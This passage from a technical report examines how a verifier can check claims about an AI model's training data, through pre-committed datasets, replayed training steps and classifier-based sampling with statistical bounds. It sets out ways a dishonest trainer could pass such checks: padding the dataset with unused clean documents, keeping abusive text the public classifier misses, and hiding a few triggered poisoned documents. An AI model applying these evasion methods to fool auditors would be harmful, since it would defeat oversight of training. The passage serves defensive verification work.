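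Committing to the data and their order before training prevents another kind of forgery, in which the forger constructs a batch that moves the weights in a chosen direction. To construct that batch, the forger has to know the weights at that step, which it can't know before training. Choi and colleagues rely on this to block the published forgeries. They also argue informally that, for large networks, it would be infeasible to find random starting weights that lead to a particular finished model. They note that this argument fails for models with a bowl-shaped loss, where every start leads to the same final weights.

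This defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during the run. The trainer can't commit to the data beforehand, although it can commit to the seeds and rules that produce the data.

How well a passed check supports a claim that certain data was left out depends on when the trainer committed to its data and how exact the replay is. If the trainer committed before training and the replays are bit-exact, a checked step is good evidence that the trainer used the recorded batch. If the trainer wrote the record afterwards and the verifier allows a tolerance, a passed check shows only that the declared data could have produced something close to the model.

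### Sampling the data with a classifier

The verifier can check a rule about content, such as a limit on abusive text, without examining each training step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer commit before training to a maximum share of documents that a public classifier may flag. The classifier is a program that decides whether a document belongs to the forbidden category. The verifier draws random documents from the committed dataset, and the trainer proves what the classifier outputs for each one without revealing the text.

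They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to get from the sample to the whole dataset. If the verifier draws n documents, then with confidence 1 − δ

true flagged share ≤ flagged share in the sample + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Suppose the classifier flags 20 of 10,000 sampled documents, or 0.2 percent, and the verifier wants 99 percent confidence. The second term, the margin of error, is √(4.6 / 20,000), or about 1.5 percent, so the upper limit on the true share is 1.7 percent. If the rule allows 1 percent, the dataset fails even though the flagged share of the sample was only a fifth of the threshold. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percent would take a sample of 2.3 million documents.

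The inequality is loose because it holds for any share, including 50 percent, where random variation is largest. For rare categories, the verifier should use the exact binomial formula. If the true share were 0.33 percent, a sample of 10,000 would contain 20 or fewer flagged documents only 1 percent of the time. The same sample so supports a limit of 0.33 percent, which is well within the rule.

The sample has to represent what the model trained on. A trainer could commit to a dataset in which most of the clean documents come after the point where training stops. If 5 percent of 10 million used documents are abusive, adding 90 million clean documents that the model never reads lowers the abusive share of the dataset to 0.5 percent. The verifier can prevent this by drawing documents from the recorded batches instead of the dataset. Counting documents can also understate how much of the text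 is abusive. If 1 percent of documents are abusive but each is ten times as long as the others, they make up 9 percent of the text. To limit the abusive share of the text, the verifier should draw random tokens and test the documents that contain them.

The classifier will also make mistakes. If it recognises only 80 percent of abusive documents, a limit of 0.33 percent on flagged documents means a limit of about 0.41 percent on abusive ones. This holds only if the trainer didn't choose documents with the classifier in mind. Because the classifier is public, an honest trainer can use it to clean its data, but a dishonest one can keep the abusive documents that it misses. The verifier could add a second classifier that it commits to beforehand and reveals only after the dataset is fixed, though an honest trainer might then fail a test it had no way to prepare for.

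A small random sample almost always misses rare documents. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 10 billion, a random sample of 10,000 has a 0.025 percent chance of including at least one. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the verifier would have to sample about 119 million documents. The classifier would then have to recognise a poisoned document, and a filter for abusive language is not designed to flag a harmless paragraph followed by a secret trigger.

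Proving the classifier's output makes large samples slow to check. At the speed Liang and colleagues reported for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, proving the output for 10,000 documents of 512 tokens each would take nearly five days. Running the classifier without a proof takes far less work. If calculating a loss takes a third as much work as training on the same text, running a one-billion-parameter classifier over the entire dataset of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 0.08 percent of the training compute, or roughly $80,000 on a $100 million run. A verifier that can run its own program on the trainer's data, inside a facility that both sides control, therefore has little reason to sample documents. It would find every document that the classifier can recognise, however rare, and would need spot-checks of the training steps only to confirm that the trainer used this dataset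 and no other.
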